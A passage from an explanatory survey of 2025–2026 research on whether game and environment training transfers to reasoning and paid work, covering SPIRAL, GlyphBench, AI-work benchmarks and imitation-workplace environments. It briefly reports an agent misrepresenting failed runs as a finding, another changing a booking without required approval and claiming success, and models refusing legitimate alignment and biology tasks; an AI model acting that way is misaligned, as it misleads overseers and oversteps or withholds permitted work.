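*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea with noughts and crosses, a negotiation game, and Kuhn poker, a simplified poker played with a three-card deck. A player who holds the lowest card and faces a bet loses one chip by folding and two by calling.

As in AlphaZero's training, one model plays both sides, and its only reward comes at the end, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. Some roles are easier than others, such as moving first in noughts and crosses, so SPIRAL adjusts for this:

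advantage = result − running average of results for that role in that game

If the first player averages 0.4, a win has an advantage of +0.6 and a loss has an advantage of −1.4. Without this adjustment, the model gradually stopped writing out its reasoning, and its mathematics score fell from 35% to 12%.

The researchers then gave the models eight tests without games. Six were in mathematics, and the other two were GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro, which covers many academic subjects. For comparison, they trained other copies to imitate 25,000 winning games played by a larger model. The table shows average scores over the eight tests.

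| Model | Before | After imitating games | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

A gain of 10 points from three tiny games is remarkable, but the large gains were all in base models, which can fail a test for reasons other than poor reasoning. The base model won 17.5% of its games of noughts and crosses against Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, while random moves won 24.5%. It won 0.2% of its games of Pig Dice, which was not in the training set, while an instruction-tuned model without the game training won 97.6%. A model that almost never wins a dice game is probably failing to give usable answers. Self-play may have fixed much of that problem, which would help on any test. The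 DeepSeek model, which already reasoned at length, gained only 1.4 points.

Another control suggests that this explanation is incomplete. The model collapsed when trained against random moves. Training against a fixed Gemini model raised its win rate from 0% to 62.5%, but improved its reasoning scores less than self-play did. A model has to give usable answers against any opponent, so the improving opponent in self-play seems to have contributed to the gains in reasoning.

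Liu and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 classify the reasoning in 290 games and 46,792 mathematics solutions to look for habits that the trained model used in both. Late in training, case-by-case analysis appeared in 72% of the games and 71% of the solutions, while calculating an average payoff appeared in 78% of the games and 28% of the solutions. These results are consistent with habits carrying over, but they are weak evidence that the games taught them, because many mathematics problems call for case-by-case analysis anyway.

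### Stratagem: rewarding reasoning that might transfer

In SPIRAL, a win reinforces everything the model wrote during the game, including rules of thumb that only make sense in poker. Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *STRATAGEM*, tried to reinforce the more widely useful reasoning by having GPT-4 rate it:

new advantage = SPIRAL's advantage × φ + 0.2 × ψ

The first rating, φ, runs from 0 to 1 and measures whether the reasoning uses general concepts, a reusable structure and general principles. A remark such as "The opponent bet, which usually means a strong card" would score near 0, and a comparison of average payoffs would score near 1. The second rating, ψ, runs from −1 to 1 and measures whether the reasoning deepens, adapts and stays coherent from turn to turn.

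For the win worth +0.6 above, the advantage rises to 0.8 if both ratings are 1. If both are 0, the model learns nothing from the win. The formula treats losses the same way, so it doesn't penalize poker-specific reasoning that loses, but it gives abstract reasoning that loses nearly the full penalty.

Stratagem trained Qwen3-4B-Base on the same three games as SPIRAL. The model's score rose from 10% to 20% on the 2024 AIME and from 50% to 60% on AMC-23, an easier mathematics competition. Its score on HumanEval, a programming test, rose by about 10 points to 77.9%.

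The AIME has 30 problems, so doubling a score from 10% to 20% means solving only three more. Such scores can also be unstable. On AMC-23, Liu and colleagues measured a rise from 42.4% to 61.6% after SPIRAL training, averaging over 32 attempts at each problem. When Feng and colleagues ran SPIRAL's own code with the same base model, the trained model scored 45%, below the base model's score in their evaluation.

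Removing ψ lowered Stratagem's AMC-23 score to 52.5%, so with φ alone it still solved about three more problems than the SPIRAL rerun. Five human experts also rated Stratagem's reasoning in games as more abstract than SPIRAL's, with averages of 4.06 and 3.24 out of 5. This confirms that training produced the style of reasoning it rewarded. It is harder to tell how much of the improvement came from the games, because GPT-4 was in effect teaching a much weaker model what good reasoning looks like.

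### GlyphBench: games compared with mathematics and code

*GlyphBench* (Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues, 2026) used far more games and compared them directly with the usual subjects of RLVR. It presents over 360 game tasks as text. The model sees a grid of symbols, with a legend for symbols such as ♣ (tree) and ≈ (water), and replies with a named action such as "move right". Most tasks last at most 512 steps and have a return between −1 and 1, which makes it easier to train on many tasks together.

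The researchers trained a single policy, starting from Qwen3.5-4B, on 100 tasks that included puzzles, mazes, dungeons, survival games, arcade games and versions of Procgen. Training took 100 steps, each with 1,024 attempts. The mean return on new instances of the same tasks rose from 0.012 to 0.319, which shows transfer to new levels. Returns rose in all six families of games, although the return on Procgen stayed below zero. The researchers left tests on unseen GlyphBench games for future work.

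They tested whether the skill carried over to Reasoning Gym, a collection of automatically generated reasoning problems. They trained two more copies of Qwen3.5-4B with the same RL method, one on 100 difficult mathematics problems and the other on 100 programming problems. Every model then made three attempts at each of 3,100 problems from 31 tasks, with up to 32,768 tokens per answer.

| Training | Correct answers |
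|---|---|
| None beyond the starting model | 56.04% |
| Programming | 58.98% |
| Mathematics | 62.29% |
| Games | 63.48% |

The next table gives the results by kind of task. The gains come from a separate run with a limit of about 16,000 tokens, and the last column shows which training did best at the longer limit.

| Kind of task | Tasks | Before → after training on games | Best training at 32,768 tokens |
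|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 6 | 71.0 → 79.2 | Games |
| ARC (patterns in grids) | 3 | 38.2 → 52.9 | Games |
| Cognition | 7 | 37.9 → 40.6 | Mathematics |
| Games | 8 | 47.9 → 60.1 | Games |
| Geometry | 2 | 50.7 → 53.3 | Mathematics |
| Graphs (networks of connected points) | 5 | 78.2 → 86.9 | Games |

Surprisingly, training on games led to better results on algebra than training on mathematics. The improvement also extended beyond the eight tasks that are themselves games. With a limit of about 8,000 tokens, accuracy on the other 23 tasks rose from 48.5% to 58.1%.

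The lead of the model trained on games over the one trained on mathematics is much less certain than its gain over the starting model. The lead was 1.2 percentage points, and the model trained on mathematics did better with limits of about 2,000 and 8,000 tokens. At 32,768 tokens, the model trained on mathematics also solved slightly more problems at least once in three attempts (74.7% compared with 74.2%), though that difference could be chance. Creus Castanyer and colleagues trained each model only once, so a second run could change the order.

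The game tasks also kept producing new situations, while the mathematics training reused the same 100 problems, and its reward soon levelled off. This variety is an advantage of games, but developers who train on mathematics normally use far more than 100 problems, as DeepSeek did for R1-Zero.

Some of the improvement came from finishing more answers within the 32,768-token limit. The starting model hit the limit in 22.6% of its answers, and the model trained on games hit it in 6.5%. Training on mathematics and code also reduced how often the model hit the limit, so this reduction alone cannot explain why the three kinds of training gave different results.

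### What changed inside networks that learned noughts and crosses

If games teach general reasoning, we might expect a trained network to represent the ideas behind good play. In *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, Nagar and Tan (2026) looked for such representations in three language models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion weights, which they trained on noughts and crosses with GRPO. (Tan had also worked on SPIRAL.) The game has only 5,478 legal positions, so a program can work out the best moves in each one.

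The models learned to play much better. Before training, they chose a best move in at most 8% of positions, even when the researchers forced them to answer in the right format. After training, they did so in 27% to 76%, depending on the model and set-up. But the best model's accuracy fell from 73% to 44% when the prompt showed the board as a diagram of characters instead of describing it in words. The models also chose matching moves only 57% of the time when a board was rotated or mirrored, although the positions were equivalent.

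The researchers then trained simple classifiers to read facts about the position from the network's internal activity. Before RL, the classifiers could already identify perfectly whose turn it was and how far the game had progressed. They could only partly identify strategic facts, such as whether the player had to block a threat, and RL did not improve this. After RL, the stage of the game separated positions about eight times more strongly in the middle of the network, while strategy and symmetry still separated them only weakly. Nagar and Tan conclude that the models got better at using information already explicit in the prompt, without forming more abstract representations of the game.

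In another experiment, the researchers copied the activity in the network's late layers from one board to another, and the model switched to the best move for the first board in 66 of 100 cases. Copying the activity in the middle layers had no effect, so the large reorganisation there did not determine the move.

These results give good reason to doubt that a higher game score means deeper reasoning, but they do not refute SPIRAL. The models were smaller, and nobody tested them on mathematics. The researchers also measured activity at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning, so they would have missed a useful method that existed only in the written steps.

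### Chess: good moves with unrelated reasoning

Chess provides some evidence about those written steps. In *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*, Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu (2026) varied the data that a model with 7 billion weights learned to imitate before RL. One version learned mostly from positions paired with the best move. Another learned mostly from likely continuations, each containing four to six moves by alternating players and an estimate of how the position would change. A third learned from the first kind of data and then the second.

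The table shows each version before and after RL. Move quality is 1 for the best legal move and 0 for the worst. A larger language model, gpt-oss-120b, rated the reasoning out of 10 for its effectiveness, efficiency and consistency with the chosen move. The last column shows the percentage of unusual positions in which each version found a checkmate.

| Data before RL | Legal moves | Move quality | Reasoning | Unusual checkmates |
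|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best moves | 55% → 98% | 0.62 → 0.82 | 5.0 → 2.2 | 7.0% → 5.3% |
| Continuations | 52% → 93% | 0.60 → 0.75 | 4.9 → 5.1 | 8.3% → 8.5% |
| Both | 54% → 98% | 0.58 → 0.83 | 5.1 → 4.8 | 10.7% → 14.8% |

The first two versions looked almost the same before RL. After RL, the version trained on best moves played better, but its explanations often had little to do with the moves it played. In one case, it discussed moving its king and rooks, then played b2 to b3, a move it had not mentioned. Dionisopoulos and colleagues suggest that it had learned to choose moves without being able to explain them, and that the other version may have learned how a game unfolds from training on continuations.

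The argument that training on games transfers to other tasks depends on the model using its written reasoning to choose moves. If it chooses them some other way, rewarding the moves does little to encourage written reasoning that would help elsewhere. Better data before RL seems to reduce this problem, though the study did not test the models outside chess.

The unusual checkmates also show how narrow the skill remained. The best version played better moves than gpt-oss-120b in ordinary positions (0.83 compared with 0.66), but it found 14.8% of the unusual checkmates, while gpt-oss-120b found 78.3%.

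### From reasoning puzzles to paid work

None of these studies measured performance on paid work. Mathematics and Reasoning Gym problems are very different in subject matter from noughts and crosses, but they are similar in form. In each case the problem is short, the prompt contains everything needed to solve it, and a program can check the answer.

Some tests come closer to everyday tasks. *CAST* (2026) describes agents that were trained on three games and then tested, with no further training, on a text simulation of household chores and on WebShop, a simulated shopping site. Creus Castanyer and colleagues cite an earlier project in which training on Sokoban or Tetris improved performance on WebShop. These simulations are still much simpler than most jobs. In the household tasks, for instance, the agent gets a list of permitted commands at every turn.

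The test closest to paid work was SWE-bench, in which a model has to fix real problems in software projects. After GlyphBench training, Qwen3.5-4B solved 36 of 500 problems in one version, down from 48, and 51 of 576 in a harder version, up from 46. Neither change is clear evidence of an effect. The model's score on recent mathematics competitions stayed at about 78%. Training on games thus improved its scores on short reasoning puzzles but had no measurable benefit for fixing software.

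All the models trained in these experiments had at most 8 billion weights, and larger ones might learn more general lessons from games. But SPIRAL's small gain on the DeepSeek model suggests that models that already reason well may gain less. Better general models also play better without training on the games. Qwen3.8-27B, with no GlyphBench training, beat the untrained Qwen3.5-4B on 270 of 303 game tasks, by an average of 0.436. That is more than the 0.307 that Qwen3.5-4B gained by training on 100 of the tasks, although the two averages cover different sets of games.

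## 2025 to 2026: How well AI agents do paid work

The models in the game experiments were small, and their tests were mostly short puzzles. Since 2025, researchers have given much larger models real commercial projects, or close copies of professional tasks, and had people judge the results. Scores rose quickly in 2026, but they are harder to interpret than the earlier results because AI companies do not disclose which tasks they trained their models on.

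### How the Remote Labor Index judges a project

Mazeika and colleagues got most of the projects in their index by hiring freelancers on Upwork, a marketplace for remote work, and buying samples of the freelancers' past work. After discarding unsuitable projects and adding some from other sources, they had 240 projects in 23 categories. Each consists of a brief, the files needed for the job, and the finished work of a human professional.

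Suppose, as an example of how the test works, that a couple wants an architect to turn a hand sketch of a cabin into a floor plan and a 3D model. The brief gives the rooms and the maximum floor area, and the files include the sketch and photographs of the site. The agent receives the brief, the files and a list of file formats that the evaluators can open. It must produce its own plan and model without asking the couple any questions.

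An evaluator then compares the agent's files with the architect's and gives one of three grades, with a written reason:

1. The agent's work is worse, and a reasonable client would not accept it.
2. It satisfies the brief as well as the architect's work, and a reasonable client would accept it.
3. It meets the standard for a 2 and is better overall than the architect's work.

The agent probably gets a 1 if the cabin's plan has a bathroom door that opens onto the stairs, even if the model of the cabin and everything else are good. The automation rate is the percentage of projects that get a 2 or a 3.

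Mazeika and colleagues report that their evaluators agreed more than 94% of the time, but almost all the work they saw in 2025 was unacceptable. Two evaluators who each passed 2.5% of projects at random would agree about 95% of the time. The figure is therefore little evidence of how consistently people judge borderline work, and that consistency matters more now that scores are higher.

The automation rate also counts a cheap project the same as one that cost over $10,000. Another measure, which the researchers call autoflation, takes prices into account. Suppose people charge $200 for one project and $1,000 for another, and an agent can do only the cheaper one, at a cost of $20. The automation rate is 50%, but the cost of getting both projects done falls by much less:

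autoflation = 1 − (20 + 1,000) ÷ (200 + 1,000) = 15%

The average price in the real index is $633, more than three times the median, so a minority of expensive projects make up much of the total value.

### From 2.5% to 41.3%

In October 2025, the best agent had an automation rate of 2.5%, or about six projects. About 46% of failures involved work below a professional standard, and about 36% involved incomplete or malformed files. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported automation rates of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

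In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers this enough to establish that Fable 5.2 can do important tasks that AI previously could not. That seems right, because the index requires a complete piece of work that a client would accept. He also writes that for most everyday purposes, Fable 5.2 is not appreciably better than Opus 5.5, which has half its score. The difference apparently matters mainly on long or difficult jobs. These are common in the index, where the average project took a professional 28.9 hours.

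Fable 5.2 still failed more than half the projects. Someone who used it would have to check every result, and checking work such as building plans may require an expert.

### GDPval and GDPx

OpenAI's GDPval has shorter tasks that come with all the necessary context. In the original 2025 tests, professionals compared a model's work with an expert's without knowing which was which, and rated the best model's work at least as good in just under half of cases. The best agent in tests by Mazeika and colleagues scored 2.5% at about the same time. They describe the GDPval result as near parity with people on tasks that many professions share, such as writing and web search. They take it as evidence that AI can help workers, but not that it can complete whole projects.

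The two tests can also rank models differently. According to Mowshowitz, Opus 5.5 still beats Fable 5.2 on GDPval-AA, Artificial Analysis's version of GDPval. Fable 5.2 is far ahead on the Remote Labor Index. Mowshowitz notes that a judge's opinion of the finished work determines the GDPval-AA score, but the Remote Labor Index also relies on judges' opinions, so this cannot fully explain the different rankings. The tests use different tasks and different judges, and it is unclear which difference matters more.

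GDPval covers occupations chosen for their contribution to the economy. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that this is a mistake, because AI's impact is very uneven and many tasks are not worth the price of the most capable models. Their test, GDPx, has 206 tasks in 11 fields where they expect those models to matter most, including chip design, law, finance and biology. It leaves out government and real estate.

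When GDPx appeared on 1 November 2026, the best model scored 12%. By 26 November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 19.3% and Fable 5.2 had reached 16.4%. Some of the failures were refusals, because both models have safeguards that can block work in cybersecurity, biology and AI alignment. Also, by default, answers to law and finance tasks get credit only if they are completely right. A model can therefore score low on GDPx and high on GDPval. GDPx is not a sample of the whole economy, so its scores cannot show what share of paid work AI can do.

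### The length of tasks

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures how long a task can be before an agent usually fails at it. The method comes from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, most of them in software, then has agents attempt the same tasks and fits a curve to the results. The curve can be written as

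chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^k)

where t is the time a person needs and k determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon, h, is the length at which the agent succeeds half the time. With invented values of eight hours for h and 1 for k, an agent would complete 89% of one-hour tasks, 80% of two-hour tasks and 20% of 32-hour tasks. An employer who needs 80% reliability could give this agent only two hours' worth of human work at a time.

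In early 2025, the longest horizon was a little under an hour, and it had doubled about every seven months since 2019. By late 2026, the best agents often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

Many projects in the Remote Labor Index are about that long, yet most agents still fail most of them. Length is only part of what makes work difficult. Software is unusually suited to RLVR. An agent can also test its code and correct its mistakes as it works, but it has no test for whether a client will like a product design.

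Office work also involves a lot of clicking and typing in ordinary programs. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of how well models use a computer, and took roughly 40 minutes per task. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes.

### Epoch AI's attempt to automate its own work

The research group Epoch AI tried a more direct approach, testing AI on the tasks that people regularly do in a particular job. One of its researchers, Anson Ho, began with his own job. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that AI failed all his tasks, though he forecast that this would change by the end of the decade.

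Epoch then extended the test to the work of other staff. Six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and the design of research projects (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Each model had its own workspace and Google account, about as much context as a new employee would get, and one attempt at each task with no human help. Epoch graded the work against the standards it sets for its staff, and a score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to AI.

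In October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra shared the lead with an average score of 65%. Hong and colleagues explain that if an employee had submitted the models' work, Epoch would have rejected it or sent it back for revision on every task. The score is therefore not the share of the work that the models could do. They may also have earned their points on the easier requirements. For example, they could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments that someone could run.

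In one failure, GPT-6 Astra had to run a small experiment on other AI models and limited the length of their output so severely that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported the missing answers as an important finding about what the models could do. In a design task, Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's style to follow but produced a cluttered chart, while Epoch's designer made a clean, simple one.

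*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports the next round, from November. Again, none of the six models met Epoch's standard for employees on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. The best result came from two Claude models, which analysed a data centre as well as a contractor would.

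In the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. These faults may be connected, since a model that cannot tell why another version is better is unlikely to revise its own. This poor judgment could cause trouble if a developer used such a model to score an agent in training, as Google DeepMind did for SIMA 2.

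No model met the standard on any task, partly because of how Epoch chose the tasks. Epoch had removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. If Epoch keeps removing tasks that AI can do, AI will always fail the remaining ones, however much of the staff's work it takes over.

The 17-point difference is good evidence that a benchmark average is a poor guide to performance in a particular job. An average can even hide differences between the benchmarks it combines. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra an overall score of 166 and Fable 5.1 a score of 164. Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, below Fable 5.1's 167. Epoch's tasks are a small sample from one employer, and GDPx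 ranks GPT-6.2 Astra above Fable 5.2, so Epoch's results do not establish that Fable 5.2 is better at paid work in general.

### Robots and proteins

Other results from 2026 make it harder to regard these models as specialists. Anthropic states that Fable 5.2 designed three working electronic devices from scratch. It also states that the model controls physical robots much better than earlier Claude models, even in tasks on which it was never explicitly trained, though it may have been trained on related ones. On RoboDojo, a test with a simulated two-armed robot, Fable 5.2 did better than most AI systems built specifically to control robots, which is remarkable for a general-purpose model. OpenAI's Dactyl, by comparison, needed about 100 years of simulated practice to learn to turn a block.

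Specialised models have also done most of the recent work in protein design. In November 2026, OpenAI asked its general-purpose GPT-6 models to design proteins that would attach to chosen targets. *OpenAI protein designs cross a threshold from prompt to lab* (Linford, 2026) reports that 35 of the 322 proteins tested in a laboratory, about 11%, attached to their targets. GPT-6.2 designed the proteins' shapes using reasoning and code, but specialised models helped to supply the sequences and choose the candidates. The result shows a general model doing a substantial part of a specialist's job with specialist tools, much as a human scientist would. Whether 11% is a good rate depends on the targets, since some are much easier to bind than others.

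Ethan Mollick, who studies how people use AI at work, defines AGI as AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks people can do with a computer. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), he concludes that Fable 5.2 is "almost" there but still falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks. He says these gaps are harder to describe now that they are no longer simple errors. His definition deliberately excludes most jobs, because using a computer is only one of the many tasks they involve.

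### Transfer or practice on similar work?

If a model produces an excellent floor plan, it may have combined what it learned from text, mathematics and programming, which would be transfer. Or its developer may have trained it on thousands of floor plans, which would be the task-based approach. The plan would look the same either way. DeepMind listed the tasks that Gato trained on, but outsiders can only guess what the leading models of 2026 trained on. Kan and colleagues, for instance, find OpenAI's newest models unpleasant to work with and attribute this to very heavy RL combined with poor examples to imitate.

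Training a model on the test tasks themselves, or on other tasks of the same kind, can raise its score without transfer. Hong and colleagues compare training models for particular benchmarks to teaching a student for a school-leaving exam. Most benchmarks can do something about training on the test tasks but very little about training on similar ones.

| Test | What makes prior training on the test tasks less likely | What could still raise the score without much transfer |
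|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | 230 of the 240 projects are private, and web searches do not find their descriptions | Training on other freelance projects |
| GDPval | Only some of the tasks are public | Training on similar documents and spreadsheets |
| METR's time horizon | Many of the tasks are private | Training on other software tasks |
| Epoch's work tasks | They come from one organisation's own work | Training on charts, data tools and research reports |

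The Remote Labor Index takes the most precautions, including barring agents from a list of websites that display some of the finished work. But Mazeika and colleagues paid freelancers an average of $41 for each sample. At that price, 10,000 similar projects would cost $410,000, which a large AI company could easily afford. No public evidence shows whether any company has trained on projects bought this way, or how much of the rise to 41.3% such training would explain.

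Epoch's November round provides some evidence that Anthropic did not train Fable 5.2 directly on the test. The model came out on 9 November, less than three weeks after Epoch publicly described its tasks, so Anthropic had little time to train on them. Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher than Fable 5.1, if Epoch graded both rounds the same way. Anthropic could still have been training its models on similar work for months.

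A better way to separate transfer from practice is to test a model on something that did not exist when it was trained. In *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart describe a test that used Slay the Spire, a card-based video game from the 2010s that models have learned a lot about, and its sequel, which came out in 2026. At the hardest setting, GPT-6 Astra won 17% of its games in the original and 35% in the sequel. The sequel is easier (the best human players win about 95% of their games, compared with about 85% in the original), but Astra's result makes it unlikely that its skill depends only on knowledge of the original. The two games are similar, so this is transfer between closely related tasks.

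Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, apply the same idea to research. In their test, InnovationEval, agents must invent a training method that improves a model as much as a method from a recent paper the agents had never seen. The first version compared the agents' methods with one in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents used thousands of dollars' worth of computing on experiments, but their best methods achieved only 15% of the published method's improvement.

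InnovationEval is much harder to pass by practising on similar tasks, because the goal is to find a method that is new to the model. But a low score does not prove that transfer failed, since inventing a good training method is difficult for people too, and the early results use only one paper for comparison. Those results agree with Epoch's work tests, in which the best models did well at programming and data analysis but had trouble designing informative experiments and interpreting the results. Developers can more easily create practice tasks for programming and data analysis, because programs can score many of them. The web also covers both subjects thoroughly, so either pretraining or RL on similar work could explain the pattern.

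## 2025 to 2026: Training on imitation workplaces, and what open-ended work needs beyond it

Since 2025, AI companies and their suppliers have tried to make other work as easy to practise as programming. They copy workplace software such as online shops, customer databases and calendars, fill the copies with invented records, and write tasks with automatic checks. An agent can then train on these tasks with GRPO, as it would on mathematics problems.

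An environment for programming can be a copy of a software project with one feature missing, which the agent has to add. *CUA-Gym* (2026) describes imitation websites on which agents practise using a computer. Surge AI, a company that sells training environments, has office tasks in 27 categories that involve spreadsheets, calendars, file systems and web search. These tasks generally take 25 to 40 steps or more.

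### One environment, from set-up to reward

Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, describe Microsoft's ThinkingBox, which imitates support desks at five kinds of company. In one task, a traveller asks to switch a $1,450 hotel booking from a suite to a deluxe room, and company policy requires a manager to approve the change first. An attempt goes as follows:

1. The environment loads the travel company's records. The agent gets a policy manual of about 3,700 words and 38 tools, 10 of which can change the records.
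2. A second language model plays the traveller. It opens with a fixed request and gives further facts only if the agent asks. It cannot see the records, and its instructions forbid it to invent facts or change its goal.
3. The agent talks to the traveller, looks things up and changes records, in whatever order it chooses.
4. When the agent finishes, a program compares the records with those that a correct solution would leave. A missing, wrong or extra change fails the check. A few tasks also set requirements for the agent's last message, such as not revealing confidential information.
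5. The reward is c₁ × c₂ × … × cₘ, where each c is 1 if the agent passes that check and 0 if it fails. A single failure therefore makes the whole reward 0.
6. The environment restores the original records for the next attempt.

In the main training run, the agent made eight attempts at each task, and GRPO compared their rewards.

The hotel booking was a test task. *ThinkingBox* (Kundu and Milletari, 2026) reports that Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B changed the booking without approval in 15 of 20 attempts, refunded money and told the traveller it was done. After 50 steps of training on a pool of 187 other tasks, it left the booking and the payments alone in all 20. The table shows its results on all 507 test tasks. The last row comes from PyTorchKR's *ThinkingBox-Training 공개* (2026), a post on a Korean programming forum.

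| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Success per attempt | 51.7% | 60.8% |
| Tasks passed in all 20 attempts | 38 | 107 |
| Tasks passed at least once in 20 attempts | 453 | 446 |

Training made the model far more reliable on tasks it could already do sometimes, but did not enable it to do new ones. Yue and colleagues had found much the same in mathematics. An employer would still care a great deal about the middle row.

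The result is weaker evidence of transfer. PyTorchKR points out that the announcement called the test out-of-distribution, but the project's own documentation described the test tasks as new tasks from the same kinds of workflow. The test tasks are therefore comparable to new levels of a familiar game.

### The bet on thousands of environments

AI companies hope that an agent trained in enough of these environments will be able to do work it has never practised. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel (2026) reports that the companies expect millions of checkable tasks in thousands of varied environments to teach general skills, such as making progress on a vague goal for weeks despite errors and ambiguity. Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, doubts this will be enough.

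Training on imitation workplaces combines the task-based and generalisation-based approaches. Developers build practice tasks for one kind of work after another, and they also expect the agent to manage kinds it has not practised. This is fairly safe for a company, because the agent learns the jobs it practised even if little carries over to others.

In a 2025 essay, *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL*, Mechanize, a start-up that builds training environments, predicted that RL agents would suddenly become more general, much as language models did with GPT-3. It expects this to happen once the environments contain tasks that would take people about 10,000 years of work. One way to create that many tasks is to have agents recreate existing software, since a program can compare the copy with the original.

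Mechanize would profit if AI companies believed this, though that does not make it wrong. The analogy is weakened by a difference in the training data. People wrote the text GPT-3 was trained on for many purposes of their own, whereas a few companies design most training environments, so the tasks in them may resemble one another in ways that real jobs do not. It is also unclear how much of GPT-3's ability came from transfer.

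In *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (Redwood Research, 2025), Ryan Greenblatt argues against expecting better training environments to cause a jump in AI progress. He expects them to drive a substantial part of future progress, but thinks they also drove much of the progress in 2024 and 2025. The existing trend therefore already includes their effect, and progress would slow without further improvements in environments. He also argues that if companies now put more effort into environments, they will take it from other projects that were nearly as useful.

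Greenblatt does think companies can afford a great many environments. A billion dollars would buy a million at $1,000 each. He guesses that the compute for RL on one hard programming task costs $10 to $1,000, so spending a similar amount to build the task is reasonable.

One objection is that AI may soon build the environments itself, making them nearly free. Greenblatt replies that AI will help people build mediocre environments well before it can build good ones alone, so the effect should be gradual. Evidence from 2026 fits this fairly well. Language models did most of the work of generating the 1,978 environments in *Agent-World* (2026), which have almost 20,000 tools between them. But *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (Yao, Pang and colleagues, 2026) examined a public collection of about 15,000 generated environments and found at least one problem in more than 60%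 of them, such as a check that was too weak or did not match the task.

Greenblatt accepts that a breakthrough is possible, and estimates that AI has had about one large break in trend per decade. The clearest acceleration of 2026 was in pretraining, where OpenAI's loss fell faster. Pretraining is a different stage of training, so this does not settle his dispute with Mechanize.

### How far practice carries over

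Training in a single environment transfers poorly. Xi and colleagues trained two small Qwen models in one of five environments at a time: an online shop, a question-answering task with a search engine, a crafting game, a simulated household and a grid world. Scores rose by 15 to 79 points in the training environment, but by an average of only about 3 points in the other four. Transfer was also erratic. Training in the grid world raised the smaller model's shopping score from 15 to 28 but lowered the larger model's from 29 to 10.

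In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu and colleagues found that as training went on, scores rose in the training environment but fell in unseen ones. They also found that realism was not the most important factor in transfer. Training on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, helped an agent in a simulated science laboratory more than training in a simulated household did, although the household tasks look far more like laboratory work.

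They think the important features are how much information the agent has to sift through and how much planning the task takes. To test the first, they added irrelevant details to what the agent saw in training, and transfer consistently improved. Training on a cluttered copy of an office program might therefore transfer better than training on a tidy one.

The study by Yao and colleagues, of Salesforce and Carnegie Mellon University, is more encouraging. Their agent works by typing commands into a computer terminal. It first learned by imitating successful examples of such work. The researchers then removed the faulty environments from the public collection, sorted the remaining 3,500 or so into eight domains, and trained copies of the agent with RL on some or all of the domains. The table shows the percentage of about 300 held-out tasks that each copy solved.

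| RL training | All held-out tasks | Data tasks | Numerical tasks | Security tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.3 | 29.2 | 45.5 | 21.9 |
| Debugging and system administration only | 49.2 | 47.7 | 57.6 | 46.9 |
| All eight domains | 53.9 | 56.9 | 69.7 | 40.6 |

Training on two domains produced almost four fifths of the overall gain, and training on four did as well as training on eight. The columns for single domains are less reliable because each has only about 40 held-out tasks on average.

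Yao and colleagues suggest that the agent already had the necessary skills from pretraining and imitation, and that RL taught it better habits for using them. The agent's habits, such as how often it repeated itself, did predict success much better than the skills it used. Given one solved and one unsolved task, a simple statistical model identified the solved one 74% of the time from the habits and about 55% of the time from the skills, compared with 50% for guessing.

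But a habit can accompany success without causing it. When the researchers rewarded the agent for checking its work before finishing, it checked more often but did no better overall. Penalising it for repeating itself did help.

All the held-out tasks came from the same generated collection as the training tasks. RL also raised the agent's average score on four outside tests of terminal work from 12.5 to 19.4, so some of the improvement transferred beyond that collection. Removing faulty environments made the gains larger. The researchers' method for doing this, RIVER, used less than 30% of the original collection. Compared with training on the whole collection, its gains over untrained models were on average 106% larger on one outside test and 30% larger on another.

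Surge AI measured how gains shrink as tests become less like the training tasks. Training a Qwen model on Surge AI's office tasks, first by imitation and then by RL, raised its score by 17.3 points on new tasks from the same collection and by 9.6, 5.3 and 3.5 points on three outside tests. The largest outside gain was on Toolathlon, which shares its name with the training collection and so is probably the outside test most similar to it. Surge AI's examples also fit the idea that RL teaches habits. In one, the model gathered the right evidence for updating a library catalogue before RL but never wrote the required file, while after RL it wrote the file and checked the contents.

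Several studies varied the number of environments, which bears more directly on Mechanize's prediction:

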